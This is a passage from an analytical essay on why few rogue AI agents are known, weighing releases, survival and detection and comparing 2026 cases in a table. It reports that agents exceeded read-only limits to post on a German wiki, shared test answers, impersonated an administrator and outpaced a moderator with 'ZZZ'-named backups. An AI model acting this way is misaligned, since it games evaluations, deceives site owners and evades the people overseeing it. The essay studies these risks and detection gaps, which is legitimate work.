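Suppose, with invented figures, that people have released 2,000 agents, 1 in 1,000 survives, and investigators recognise 1 in 10 of the survivors. The expected number of known survivors is then 0.2, and there is about an 82 per cent chance of there being none. At those rates, it would take 30,000 releases to bring that chance down to about 5 per cent. If 1 in 100 survived and investigators recognised half of them, 2,000 releases would produce ten known survivors on average, and having none would be very surprising. The absence of known survivors therefore rules out a combination of many releases, good survival and good detection, but it can't show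 which of the three is missing.

The hostile operators in the Taiwan and Zhuhai cases chose to keep control, which supports the explanation that few people who want to do harm want a rogue release. That explanation applies much less well to everyone else. For example, the artificial-life researchers wanted a program that lasts, though there may not be many people like them.

There is more direct evidence that such agents don't work yet. Agents have earned very little money by honest means, the Zhuhai agent couldn't break in unaided, and the smaller open models in Anthropic's tests couldn't spread between household devices without help from a much larger one. But each result comes from a particular model at a particular time. The explanation also applies less well to an agent that sits on one machine and steals a small amount of computing power, which needs much less skill than spreading.

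### Two months on a German wiki

The explanation that nobody has noticed is more credible because OpenAI's agents spent weeks in 2026 writing on a public website. Dima (2026) gives the researchers' timeline in *Agenți AI au folosit un site german pentru a comunica*. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not publish on it. They first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May. On 24 May they succeeded at DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and from 16 June they used it to swap answers. Fortune (2026) reports that they used the site for roughly two months.

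The researchers believe that the agents had to look up information in several rounds, with much less time after the first. Agents that had already seen a question left notes for others that might get it next. *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a dpa-AFX news report, adds that some agents posed as one of the site's administrators, using an account with a nearly identical name. It puts the number of messages at about 18,000.

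A moderator began deleting the pages in June. The agents responded by making backups. One had noticed that the deletions were running in alphabetical order, and some of the backups had names beginning "ZZZ", apparently to make them less likely to be deleted. The agents wrote new pages faster than the moderator could delete them.

Outsiders worked out what was happening only in late August, when Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader, found more than 15,000 edits while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", so they weren't hard to recognise. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. The company confirmed that the agents were its own after the researchers published their report on 4 September.

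The moderator had noticed the pages by June and was trying to remove them, but it took another two months for anyone outside the company to connect them with OpenAI's agents and tell the public. If that can happen with thousands of signed messages, a quiet agent with an ordinary-looking account could go undetected for much longer.

People found more sites once they knew what to look for. Von Arx's group counted credible signs of agents on 23 further sites, and she said in a follow-up story carried by Euronext that "We have no idea how much is out there". Most of the finds are small. A second Fortune (2026) report describes how agents edited a teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times over the late spring and early summer. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers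 millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, points out that Wikimedia had to discover this itself.

Volunteers have not traced most of the other sites to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). An ownerless agent could be behind some of them. But an agent with an unknown owner usually still has one, and much of this activity looks like more of the same swarm, with agents helping one another through test questions. The volunteers' method is also less likely to find other people's agents than more of the same ones. One volunteer, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave his own agent the data from the German wiki and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases.

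Poor detection is a more convincing explanation for some agents than for others. An agent that made no copies and paid its bills could easily escape notice. One that doubled every three days from the day of the first successful wiki edit would have had about a billion copies after 90 days, if it could find that many machines, and people would have noticed long before then. One that doubled every month would have had only eight. So it is very unlikely that fast-growing agents have been at large for months, but there could be a few slow or solitary ones.

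### The cases side by side

The table describes the earlier cases in enough detail to compare them. The last column shows whether the agent could carry on without the people who ran it.

| Case | Why people ran it | Skill they supplied | Who paid | Survival on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT, 2023 | Probably attention | Setting up free software | Its maker, presumably | No sign of any |
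| Spore.fun, 2024 | Science and business | Professional developers | Buyers of the agents' tokens | Only while people buy tokens |
| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Curiosity | Some technical experience | The operator | None: the operator deleted it |
| Zhuhai operator, May 2026 | Opportunistic hacking | A security researcher's | The operator, presumably | Not tried |
| German wiki, from May 2026 | OpenAI's own work on its models | Company engineers' | OpenAI | Not tried |
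| Taiwan, July 2026 | Probably spying | Expert tuning of free tools | Unknown | Not tried |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | Company engineers' | OpenAI | Not tried |
| Symantec's decoy, summer 2026 | Theft | A purpose-built attack tool | Owners of hijacked AI services, if it worked | Not tried |

In this small group, the people with hostile aims kept control of their agents, while the agents that did things nobody had asked for belonged to people or companies with ordinary aims. This is what the view about mild motives would predict. The operation with the most serious target had an operator throughout, which is a reason not to treat every alarming use of agents as a step towards rogue releases.

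The last column is the least informative. In five of the eight cases nobody tried to make the agent last, so those cases can't show whether it could have. The survival view predicts many releases that stopped running, but the agents recorded here mostly had owners. Such releases may well exist without being recorded, because an agent that stops when its credit runs out doesn't make the news.

The eight cases are too few, and they aren't a fair sample. People learned of most of them because someone made a mistake. Dream found the Taiwan attackers' files online. Unit 42 found the Zhuhai operation because the owner asked the agent to start a file server and it shared the whole home directory, including passwords and logs. Symantec's evidence came from operators who mistook a decoy for a working AI service. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 careful groups and 100 careless ones run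 operations like these, and that investigators find 1 in 100 of the careful groups and 1 in 5 of the careless ones. They would publish 21 cases, 20 of them from careless groups, and readers would think that hardly any attackers knew how to hide. A sample like that understates both how skilled attackers are and how long their agents last.

Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd said the Taiwan attack wasn't the first AI-driven attack on a government, only "the first one we've heard about". He gave no figures, but he is probably right that others went unreported.

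Other biases affect who appears in the table. Two of the eight cases come from OpenAI, partly because it runs very many agents and partly because researchers searched specifically for its agents. MJ Rathbun is included because it attacked someone who could investigate and write about it. Thousands of other curious people may have left agents running that did nothing memorable. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish dramatic attacks, and Unit 42's report lists the Palo Alto products that would protect against the attack it describes.

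Better counts would have to come from companies that can see agents even when nothing goes wrong. Model providers and hosting companies know which accounts keep running agents after their owners stop logging in, and they could publish the numbers without naming anyone. OpenAI has promised a framework for disclosing incidents like the one on the German wiki. According to AI Central, in August more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared system for tracking and reporting rogue agents. The proposed system would be most useful for this question if it also recorded harmless agents and those that stopped running.
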